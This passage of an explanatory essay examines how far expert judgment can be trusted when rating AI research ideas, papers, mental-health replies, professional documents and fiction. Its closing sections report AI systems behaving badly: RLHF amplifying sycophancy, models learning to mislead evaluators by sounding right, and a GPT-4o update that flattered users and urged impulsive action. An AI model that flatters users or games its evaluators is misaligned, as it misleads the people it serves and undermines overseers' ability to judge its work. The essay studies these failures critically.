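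If these results hold up, the experts' problem is mainly a lack of feedback. The system was trained on the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons, while a researcher sees the outcomes of her own projects, perhaps a few a year, and reads about other people's mostly when they succeed. She can pick up false cues this way. According to Wen and colleagues, the experts were often misled by ideas that involved complicated mathematics but turned out not to work. The superforecasters had plenty of scored results to learn from.

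### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Reviewers disagree even when a paper is finished and they can see its results. In experiments in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. The committees therefore agreed about 75 percent of the time, but chance alone would produce about 62.5 percent agreement, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.33.

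Kirgis and colleagues wanted better-informed reviewers for research by AI agents. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published them, gave each team's question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the teams to review what it produced. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that people can adjust separately. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new cases. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and separate computing time for experiments.

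The agents did all the engineering. The teams thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like the ones they had started with themselves. But the agents dropped the ambitious hypotheses after small tests, and both ended up with mainly negative findings. The teams gave the traits paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the alarm paper 1, a strong reject. As with the AI ideas in Si's study, the experts could tell little from a promising start about how the work would turn out.

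Some of the teams' objections are easy for an outsider to check, and others are not.

| Objection | Paper | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A few failed attempts don't prove that no signal inside the model could work | Alarm | Follow the argument |
| The main text and an appendix describe different alarms | Alarm | Compare the two passages |
| The alarm copies earlier published methods | Alarm | Read the earlier papers |
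| Training a model on words typical of a trait and then counting such words may exaggerate success | Traits | Measure the trait another way |
| The results do not extend from five traits to ten | Traits | Look at the paper's own results |
| The five traits seem hand-picked | Traits | Repeat the experiment with others |
| The writing is hard to follow | Both | Ask other researchers to summarize the paper |
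| The findings are of limited interest | Both | Wait several years |

In his review of the alarm paper, Viet Nguyen relies almost entirely on flaws that readers can check for themselves. The paper's central claim doesn't follow from its evidence, and its one positive contribution may not be new. A reader could reject the paper for these reasons without sharing Nguyen's taste.

The traits paper is harder to judge. The word-counting problem could undermine its main measurements, but David Africa also objected that the approach's use was unclear. He complained that the paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. That is the bias to worry about when people review a rival answer to their own question, because an agent could miss the point of their paper and still find out something worth knowing.

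Both reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and add that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers raised many of the same objections, which suggests that the flaws were real. But the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft, so nobody knows whether those reviewers can recognize a good paper.

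The AI reviews tended to list serious flaws among many minor ones, whereas the teams picked out the flaws that mattered most. Judging which flaws matter is a large part of an expert reviewer's skill, and these judgments can be partly checked. If a reviewer says a flaw is fatal, someone can fix it and see whether the conclusion changes. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol later tried the alarm question again and failed in similar ways, but two questions are far too few to show how often agents would fail on others.

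### Errors, feasibility and importance

Judgments about errors in method come closest to meeting both conditions for skilled intuition. The cues are in the text, and a researcher who regularly runs experiments learns from failed reruns and critical colleagues which shortcuts cause trouble. But she also has to look for those cues. Every proposal in Si's first study included a step-by-step experiment plan, yet the reviewers rarely discussed its details. The second panel criticized missing comparisons and unsuitable measurements, some of which a careful reader could have noticed in the plan. A reviewer's feeling that an experiment is sound therefore means more if someone has asked her specifically about it.

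Judgments of feasibility partly meet the conditions for trusting intuition. Researchers learn within weeks when their own plans are too expensive or need data they can't get, so they get feedback on feasibility, at least for the kind of work they do themselves. Some of the cues are also plain facts, such as whether a dataset exists. One AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another called for two datasets that lacked the information it needed. The people carrying out the ideas caught these problems because they had to do the work. Someone who would have to carry out a proposal is probably a better judge of its feasibility than a more eminent researcher who wouldn't, though neither of Si's studies tested this.

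It is harder to judge whether a feasible method will work. Valid cues probably exist, but the experts in Wen's study had not learned them and did no better than chance. Likely importance is even harder to judge, because it depends on what other researchers do over many years, and because acceptance itself brings a paper attention. The AI ideas' first excitement scores had a correlation of −0.32 with their later ones, the worst result of any measure.

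If a laboratory has 50 AI proposals and money to try five, its reviewers can usefully reject those that depend on an unobtainable dataset or an invalid comparison. But if 20 proposals remain, the evidence gives little reason to think that the five the reviewers find most exciting will turn out better than five drawn at random from the 20.

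## Judging AI advice, professional work and writing

Researchers can at least try out an idea and measure what happens. When a chatbot advises a man who is unhappy in his marriage, the experts who rated the advice never find out whether he followed it. Feedback is also scarce in much professional work. A consultant who admires a sales plan seldom learns whether a different plan would have led to more sales.

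Experts often disagree about AI advice, sometimes because they make different predictions that nobody has checked. If one therapist thinks blunt advice will help a user and another thinks it will upset him, following up enough people like him would show who is right. At other times, experts disagree because they hold different standards. If one thinks a chatbot should comfort people and another thinks it should only send them to a professional, follow-up can't settle the disagreement, because they want different things. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask the experts whether they would still disagree if they knew exactly what the advice had done.

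Many disagreements are partly about facts and partly about standards. In *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), two science educators checked AI ratings of 12 school science units from established teaching programs. In one lesson, third graders build sculptures that balance on a point. One educator gave the lesson 3, the top score, because the children predict, test and revise. The other gave it 1 because nothing prompts them to use ideas such as force, so the lesson could become arts and crafts. A test afterwards would show whether the children had learned anything about balance, but not whether a science lesson has to name the ideas it teaches.

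### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied expert disagreement in mental health, where it could lead to deaths. They wrote messages from imaginary people with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and collected 360 responses, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practicing on other examples. Then each scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

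The table gives the intraclass correlation for each factor. A common guideline calls anything below 0.40 poor.

| Factor | What the psychiatrists judged | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Whether the response is clear about the limits of an AI system | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | How likely someone is to act on harmful content | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm | How bad the harm could be | 0.19 |
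| Correctness | Whether it fits the clinical evidence | 0.20 |
| Empathy | Warmth, compassion and lack of stigma | 0.20 |
| Relevance | Whether it addresses what the person asked | 0.26 |
| Actionability | Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 |
| Active listening | How well it reflects what the person said | 0.30 |

The figure was 0.27 for all eight factors together, so only about a quarter of the variation in scores came from real differences between the responses.

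Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although their figures show very slightly more disagreement about hallucinations than about suicide. Scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed on every topic, and somewhat more on those where a mistake would be most dangerous.

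Interviews after the ratings revealed three outlooks. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed it if not. Expert B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold response may lead a person to close the chat and not try again. Expert C gave the lowest scores overall and wanted responses to take account of the user's culture and circumstances.

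These outlooks led to the largest scoring differences on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the response included a reminder that it came from an AI system, not a professional. Few did, so C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she feels hopeless, and it replies with two kind sentences and the number of a crisis line. A would probably approve. B might find the reply too brief to keep her talking, and C would mark it down for not saying that it came from an AI system. A company could test B's prediction by counting how many people continue the conversation or call the line. C's rule may also rest on a prediction, such as that a reminder would stop people from relying too much on chatbots. But if C thinks people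 have a right to the reminder whatever its effects, evidence about those effects won't change C's mind.

### Is the disagreement a matter of principle?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that more training or discussion would not have led them to agree. The scores for boundaries support this. Random error could not lead one psychiatrist to give the same low score to 92 percent of the responses, and C's explanation closely matches the scores.

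The results for the other factors are harder to interpret, because a low intraclass correlation can also mean that the responses hardly differed. If nearly all the responses are equally safe, most of the small variation in scores will come from the psychiatrists, even if they never disagree by much. This may have happened with the two harm factors. Their correlations were below 0.20, yet the scores deviated by only 0.36 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the model.

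The harm scores also make it unclear whether Expert C was consistently strict. Jafari and colleagues say that C gave the highest scores for harm, and infer that C thought the responses more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. That inference requires a high score to mean more harm, but they also describe 5 as the best score on every factor. If that is right, C thought the responses were safer than A and B did, and so was not consistently strict.

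With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, we can't tell whether differences in their ratings come from the outlooks or from personal habits. The interviews help less than they seem to, because people can give sensible reasons for their judgments without knowing which cues produced them. No one rated the same response twice, so we also can't tell how often a psychiatrist would have disagreed with their own earlier rating.

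The psychiatrists may also have pictured different users. They saw a message and a response but weren't told the user's age, medical history or family situation, and Expert B pointed out that each rater has to imagine who is reading. They might disagree less if all three knew, for example, that the user was a 16-year-old who lives with her parents.

Above all, nobody knew how the responses would affect a real person. "There's no blood test for a good response," said Expert B. Even with real patients, psychiatrists get little useful feedback on the most serious question, suicide risk. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgments of that risk were only marginally better than chance. All three experts' outlooks are reasonable, but no one has shown which protects people best. Averaging their scores would not settle this, since a response that got a 4 from Expert A and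 a 2 from Expert C would average 3, a score neither expert gave.

### Comfort and agreement

Experts may agree more when they describe what a response does than when they grade it. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides emotional support into three behaviors: soothing, which comforts the person; reframing, which offers another way to see the situation; and endorsing, which agrees with the person's account of what happened and who is to blame. If a woman writes that her sister deliberately ignored her birthday, "That must have hurt" soothes, "Could she have been overwhelmed at work?" reframes, and "She clearly doesn't respect you" endorses.

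The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna answer about 3,000 Reddit posts three times each, once with no special role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models rated nearly 9,000 replies. The model soothed more in either role than without one. But as a friend it endorsed more and reframed less, while as a therapist it did the opposite. It agreed with people's explanations of events 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist.

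Two raters from a university counseling program checked 60 of the replies. Ninety-four American adults without such training also rated replies, about three per reply. The last column of the table counts only behavior that both trained raters identified, and shows how much of it a majority of the lay raters noticed.

| | Agreement between trained raters (kappa) | Agreement between lay raters (intraclass correlation) | Share that lay raters noticed |
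|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

The trained raters agreed well about soothing and fairly well about reframing, but much less about endorsement. The sample was small, so their true agreement on endorsement could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Endorsement is also hard to judge, because a reply like "Anyone would be angry about that" both comforts the woman and half agrees that her sister behaved badly.

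The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters found. They also rated the roles about equally helpful, giving the friend 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist 2.78. A company that chose between these two roles by asking people which replies seemed helpful would therefore learn almost nothing about how often each one tells users they are right.

The trained raters recorded what each reply did, not which reply was best for the person, so the results do not show that the lay raters preferred worse advice. Endorsement may even be the right response, since the sister may have been cruel, and a rater who hears only one side can't tell. Chi and colleagues think endorsement could make conflicts worse, but they did not follow anyone to find out. Their lay raters were also reading about strangers' problems, and someone in the middle of a quarrel might like being told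 she is right much more than a stranger would.

The agreement of 0.80 on soothing looks far better than the psychiatrists' 0.20 on empathy. Part of the difference may come from the sample, because Chi and colleagues deliberately included replies with a wide range of endorsement scores, and varied cases make agreement look higher. Their two trained raters also came from the same program and may have learned similar standards. The tasks differed too. Raters can judge whether a reply comforts someone from cues in the text, but to judge whether it shows enough empathy, they also have to decide how much is enough.

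### Comparing professional documents

Professional documents have clearer purposes than a conversation about a quarrel, and OpenAI has had experts compare them on a large scale. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to turn their own work into tasks for AI systems. The professionals came from 44 occupations, including social work and film editing. Each task came with a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work.

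For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation ranked two or more pieces of work without being told whether a person or an AI system had produced them. Comparisons averaged more than an hour, so a manager who glances at two reports can't assume her first impression is as good as the careful comparisons behind these results.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first round. Graders rated its work as better than the professional's or equally good in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Because this figure includes ties, a model exactly as good as the professional would score above 50 percent. If the two tied 10 percent of the time, for example, the model would win or tie 55 percent of comparisons.

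Scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 220 tasks, a score of about 85 percent has a standard error of up to 2.4 points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. These scores are comparable with the 2025 ones only if the graders were again professionals with similar standards.

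More recent results compare AI models with one another instead of with professionals, so they don't show how often a professional would have done better. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) uses GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of the test that gives models Elo scores like those of chess players. Claude Fable 5 scored about 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,748. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that adapted the test, put the newer GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, Sol's work would beat Astra's about 56 percent of the time.

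### How far the graders agreed

The graders in the original study agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. If every comparison had one right answer, each grader would be wrong about 18 percent of the time, by the calculation used earlier for the judges of AI proofs, and a majority of three would be wrong about 8 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each model on each task, so their overall scores are much steadier than a single grader's judgment.

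But many comparisons probably had no single right answer. Graders considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and one accountant may forgive an ugly spreadsheet that another would reject. The 71 percent also comes from a time when the best models' work was close in quality to the professionals'. Graders should agree more often when one piece of work is clearly better.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the work itself unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognized the AI version could have marked it down out of dislike or up out of admiration.

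### What a win shows about usefulness

A win means that a professional studied the files and preferred the AI system's finished work to another professional's. An employer would also want to know how bad the losing work is, how long checking takes, and whether the task resembles the real job.

Patwardhan and colleagues had more professionals rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a human. In nearly half of the ratings, they judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the human version. In about 29 percent, they judged it bad or worse, including about 3 percent in which they judged it catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23 percent, they thought GPT-5's version was better. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, about one in 55 pieces of its work might be catastrophic. A catastrophic error lowers the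 win rate no more than a loss due to a dull slide layout.

Checking also takes time. The professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose a professional uses GPT-5's attempt when it beats a human's, which happened 39 percent of the time, and otherwise does the task herself. She will spend an average of 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 355 minutes, plus a few minutes for the model to work, which saves about 11 percent of her time. At GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 percent, the same calculation gives 170 minutes plus the model's time, less than half the time she would need alone.

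This assumes she can tell which attempts are good enough. Two graders disagreed on about three in ten comparisons, so she will probably redo some good work and send out some bad work. Her job is also harder than the graders', because she usually has no second version to compare with the model's.

Appearance affects the results too. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. When the researchers told it to check its work thoroughly, especially the layout, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Better formatting matters to a client reading the report, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

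The tasks were also more clearly defined than most jobs. Each request explained what was needed, and none of the tasks depended on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or having much unwritten knowledge. When the researchers cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. An employee who can find out what the boss wants may therefore be more useful than a model that writes a better report.

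Finally, the graders judged the work without seeing what happened when someone used it. A nurse can see that a care plan is thorough, but not whether the patient's family will follow it. So a high GDPval score is good evidence that a model can produce work that professionals like when the request is clear, but weaker evidence that the work will achieve its purpose. Finding that out requires tracking what happens when people use some of it.

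### Literary writing before and after fine-tuning

Readers' preferences come closer to setting the standard for literature than for advice, because a short story is meant largely to please its readers, while a care plan has to do more than that. But readers differ, and trained writers may notice things that others miss.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs and three AI systems wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. 159 readers, some of them MFA students and the rest members of the public, compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

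At first the AI systems worked from instructions and examples. The trained readers strongly preferred the human passages for quality and for how well they captured the author's style. The members of the public gave mixed verdicts. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on individual authors' complete works. The table shows the trained readers' preferences as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no preference, below 1 means they preferred the human writers, and above 1 means they preferred the AI system.

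| Trained readers' preference | AI with instructions and examples | AI fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preferences on both style and quality, and the public's preferences shifted in the same direction. The reversal was much stronger for style, which makes sense because the system had been trained on the work of the author it was imitating.

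Fine-tuning may have made the AI passages both better and harder to recognize. The best automatic detector flagged 97 percent of the earlier passages and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, and the researchers attributed the trained readers' change in preference to the disappearance of quirks such as clichés. The readers may have been prejudiced against prose that sounded like AI, but clichés also make a story worse, so their judgments could have been right both before and after the fine-tuning.

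The results show that an expert's low opinion of AI writing can go out of date quickly. A trained reader who had learned from the earlier passages that AI prose is poor would have been wrong to assume the same of those from fine-tuned models. But the experiment doesn't show that an AI system can write a good novel. A 450-word passage doesn't need a plot that holds together over 300 pages, and an imitation of an admired author is easier to judge than a new style.

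### Telling who wrote a text

Some people are extremely good at a different task, recognizing AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people whether nonfiction articles were written by a person or an AI system. Five frequent users of language models each read 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They had no special training, and the researchers had disguised some of the AI articles by paraphrasing them or making them sound more human. People who seldom used such models did little better than guessing.

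This skill meets both conditions for trusting intuition. The articles contained cues, such as words that language models overuse and an unusually formal tone. Frequent users had plenty of chances to learn these cues, because anyone who asks a model for a draft knows that the model wrote it. Unlike a story's quality, an article's authorship is a fact that researchers can record beforehand.

The result applies to the models and disguises that the researchers tested. Newer models may use different words, and a model fine-tuned on one author may lose many of the old signs, as the literary experiment suggests. Someone who recognized nearly every AI article in early 2025 should test herself again on recent ones. An editor or teacher working alone will probably make more mistakes than a majority vote of five people.

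Recognizing whether a person or an AI wrote a text does not tell a reader whether the text is good. Suppose an editor can always tell AI articles from human ones and always prefers the human one. If the human article is better in 80 of 100 pairs, she will choose the better article 80 times without judging quality, and reject it the other 20 times. Her publisher could test whether she can judge quality by giving her pairs in which both articles are by AI or both are by people, so that recognizing the source doesn't help.

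It would also help to show her the same article on different days, once under a person's name and once under an AI system's. If she scores it lower under the AI system's name, she is judging the author as well as the writing. A similar check would suit the GDPval graders, since a professional who uses AI every day may recognize its work within a paragraph.

The table covers the judgments in this section. "Reliable" means that the experts agreed well or, for authorship, were usually right.

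| Judgment | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI system wrote an article | Reliable for frequent users of language models, on the kinds of text tested | Five of them together made one mistake in 300 |
| Whether a reply comforts someone or offers another view | Reliable in one small sample | Two trained raters reached kappas of 0.80 and 0.69 |
| Whether a reply endorses the person's account | Disputed | The same raters reached only 0.40 |
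| Whether a mental health response is safe, empathetic and clear about its limits | Disputed | Three psychiatrists had intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 |
| Which of two professional documents is better | Disputed in close cases | Graders agreed 71 percent of the time |
| Which of two short literary passages is better | Disputed | Trained readers and the public differed at first, and both shifted toward AI after fine-tuning |
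| Whether advice will help the person who receives it | Untested | Neither study of advice followed anyone afterwards |
| Whether a winning document will be useful in the job | Untested | Graders judged the document, not its results |
| Whether people who recognize AI text can judge its quality fairly | Untested | The detection study asked only who wrote each article |

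## When a model is trained on expert preferences

When an editor picks the better of two AI drafts, developers can use that choice and thousands like it to train the next version of the system, so her judgment can shape the drafts she sees later. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

It starts with preference comparisons. People see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Developers may give them guidelines, but the choice itself records only which output they preferred, not why. Developers then train a reward model, a separate AI model that gives each output a number, and adjust it until the numbers predict people's choices. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between the two numbers matters:

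chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The chance is 50 percent if the numbers are equal, 73 percent if A's number is one point higher, and 88 percent if it is two points higher.

Next, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually also penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is how strongly training favors higher scores. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 percent of its responses, and these score one point higher than the rest. Training with β = 1 raises the share of flattery to 23 percent, and β = 2 raises it to 45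 percent.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In "best-of-N" selection, the language model writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score.

### The case for learning from choices

Preference training appeals to developers because experts can choose well without being able to explain their choices. The neonatal nurses recognized infections before anyone had listed the signs they were using. A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output, can include only the cues that someone has put into words.

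Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much a written list of criteria misses. They collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, such as votes on stories and decisions to accept papers. They then compared two kinds of model. One kind predicted these judgments from written criteria and automatic checks, and the other also learned directly from the texts and the judgments.

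The written criteria correctly predicted which of two Reddit short stories was more popular with voters about 67 percent of the time, and the full model did so 79 percent of the time. Some of the full model's lead came from features unrelated to quality. The researchers estimated that, after correcting for these, its accuracy would level off at about 73 percent.

The written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 percent in humor, creative writing and peer review. When the full model and the model limited to written criteria disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. So people share unwritten preferences that a model can learn.

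Some of what the criteria missed looks like real quality. Two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, and they noticed clear writing, surprising turns and new ideas. But shared preferences can also be prejudices, and the full model learns those too. The gap between the full model and the criteria was smaller where experts picked winners than where crowds voted. Written criteria explained 64 percent of the predictable preference for prizewinning papers and 58 percent for highly cited ones.

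A second advantage of comparisons over scores is that a judge's harshness doesn't affect them. Scores can also be very unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content had received ratings from one end of the scale to the other. But according to the same paper, the order in which people see responses can affect their judgment, and people may have no real preference between two routine answers. If they have to choose anyway, the resulting label looks just like a considered one. Developers can check how often this happens by showing judges some pairs twice, with the order reversed.

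A comparison also leaves out how much better one output is. Suppose a lawyer can draft a contract in two ways, and can't tell beforehand which contracts will lead to a dispute. An expert would give the first way 82 out of 100 in nine cases out of ten because it is slightly neater, but 0 in the tenth because it leaves the client unprotected. The second way always scores 80. The first wins nine comparisons out of ten, although its average score is 73.8 and the second's is 80.

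*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses voting theory to show that training on comparisons can fall well short of the best result, even when the comparisons are unlimited and error-free. It finds that this limitation mainly hinders robust strategies, including most reasoning behaviors, such as going back to correct an earlier step. This may be why RLHF has done better at teaching models to follow instructions and behave safely than at teaching them to reason.

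### Choosing the best of 16

The main difficulty is that training rewards whatever the judge responds to. When a person writes a legal memo, exact page references are a fairly good sign of care, because the writer probably had to open the cases to find them. A senior partner who has learned this will tend to prefer memos with page references. If developers train a model on her preferences, it will produce more of them, whether or not the cases support its argument. Page references then lose some or all of their validity as a cue, and the partner may not notice, because the memos look better to her than before.

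Suppose an expert's score for an output is its quality plus its appeal, where appeal is anything that raises her score without making the output better. Quality and appeal are independent and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for appeal. She scores 16 outputs and keeps the best.

The score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 3.95 points above average. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance in scores and appeal for four fifths. The 3.95 points divide in the same proportion, so only 0.79 come from quality and 3.16 from appeal.

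The table shows what happens when appeal sways the expert less.

| Standard deviation of appeal | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |

The expert who is most swayed by appeal sees the largest improvement, even though her choices improve quality the least. Giving her more outputs to choose from does little to make up for this. Even if she chose the best of 10,000, the gain in quality would be about 1.72, slightly less than an expert who ignored appeal would get by choosing the best of 16.

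In this example, selection never makes quality worse, because making an answer more appealing doesn't lower its quality. Often it does, as when keeping a confident tone means leaving out a necessary warning. If quality and appeal have a correlation of −0.6, the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores 2.85 points above average, but its quality is 0.22 points below average, so the expert would do better to pick one at random.

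### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Selection makes a trait more common if, among the responses the model already gives, those with the trait score higher on average than those without it. (Strictly, the comparison is between the average weights that the selection method gives to those scores.) If the model never shows the trait, or always does, selection can't change how common it is.

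They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models then scored the responses. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the responses that agreed got the higher average score.

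As N grew, best-of-N selection made the model agree with users' mistakes more often on those questions and less often on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful, rather than more sycophantic, where the judges' choices favor the truth. But a reward model that is right about most questions can still make the model worse on the rest.

Response length is another well-studied example. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a 2024 study that attributed much of the measured benefit of preference training to longer responses, which raters tend to prefer. It also cites a 2023 finding that optimizing for a reward model's score eventually lowers the quality that the score was meant to measure.

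### Evaluators' errors before and after training

These results concern reward models. The best-known attempt to measure the effect on people's judgment is an early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long story. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

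| | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, people approved the models' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first setting, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent at least as much time on the newer outputs, so they had not become careless, but the faults they knew how to look for had become rarer. Before training, wrong arguments often contradicted themselves and wrong programs often failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Both happened less often after training.

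Later work casts doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that it had cut the stories very short during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, the part the model saw was not enough to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

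When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason first, RLHF raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were cut short, a milder version of the same problem, but they did not rerun that task.

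Chandna and colleagues dispute that this experiment shows how often normal training on human feedback rewards misleading people, though not that it can do so. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything. On that reading, the two sets of results are consistent. A model whose judges could not check its answers learned to sound right, while a model with access to the facts, scored by a judge that also had them, learned to be right more often. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

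The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much RLHF will raise an expert's error rate. They are better evidence that people who cannot check an output rely on cues, such as consistency, that training can produce without making the output correct. The evaluators were also not specialists with unlimited time, so neither study shows how an experienced specialist would have performed.

### The GPT-4o update

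An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, provided clearer evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between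 the testers' feeling and the measurements, and it went with the measurements and released the update.

The release was complete by Friday, April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It described the release as "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

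A few testers noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings of many more users, probably mainly because they were judging something else. A user who presses thumbs-up is saying that he liked a response. The testers knew OpenAI's written principles for its models, which discourage sycophancy, and were asking whether the model should behave this way. More ratings would have measured users' liking more precisely, but wouldn't have helped answer the testers' question.

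The A/B test was also a weak check on the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. If users tend to reward agreement, agreeable answers will score higher in both the training and the test. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence.

The testers also had practice. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the testers spent a lot of time with each one, so they had a good idea of what was normal. Their reaction resembles that of the fire officer who sensed that something was wrong and ordered his men out of the burning house. Most users, by contrast, had no reason to compare the new version carefully with earlier ones.

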